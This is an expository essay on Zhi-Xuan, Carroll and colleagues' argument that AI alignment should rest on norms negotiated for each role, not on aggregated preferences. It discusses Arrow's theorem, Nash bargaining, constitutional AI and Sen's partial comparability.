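*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the goal of maximising aggregate preferences. It proposes that each AI system should follow norms suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would serve its user within limits that protect others.

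Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to a single scale of utility, first because even one person's values may have no common measure. Someone facing a hard choice may not rank the options at all. If so, no utility function describes that person, and comparisons between people can only be more difficult. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think some comparisons are possible, and that if one person finds a mask inconvenient and another would fall severely ill without it, the illness should count for more. But they insist that any comparison "stands in need of further normative justification", which utility theory can't supply. They also doubt that people will ever agree on one scale for ranking all consequences, and fear that a few powerful actors would end up setting the weights.

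Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when annotators judge whether a response is harmful, they are giving evidence about a standard, not expressing preferences about their own lives. It therefore makes sense to ask whether an annotator has applied the standard correctly, and to give more weight to people who know more about the harm in question. A norm can also conflict with what most users prefer. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that writes copies of copyrighted stories, but a norm could give the copyright holders a veto.

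Requiring everyone's consent to a norm is demanding, however, because the group then has no collective view wherever people disagree. This gives up the completeness that Arrow's social ordering condition requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people can use separate systems when the effects on others are small, and may at least agree on minimum safety standards when the effects are large. A system could also follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. But to predict the result of a hypothetical negotiation, it would need to know what each person wants, what happens if the talks fail and how a fair bargain divides the gains. The Nash product requires the same inputs and is also sensitive to the fallback. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an agreement is fair only if people start from a fair position, and they leave open exactly what makes a starting position fair.

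If people vote on norms instead, Arrow's theorem applies to the vote once there are three or more proposals. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written list of principles. Someone has to combine people's views about what goes on the list and decide what the model does when two principles conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree more easily on principles than on a way of comparing everyone's preferences. This is plausible for general principles but less so for the details that decide particular cases, and they offer no data on it.

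The mask example suggests a position between a single scale and no comparison at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention Sen's work on partial comparability, which allows rough comparisons without an exact exchange rate between people's utilities. In the three-person example, suppose we know only that no one's unit of utility is worth more than 5/3 times anyone else's. B then has the highest total under any weights in that range, so the system can choose it. If the units might differ by a factor of ten, no option is certain to have the highest total, and the system would need better information or a different rule.
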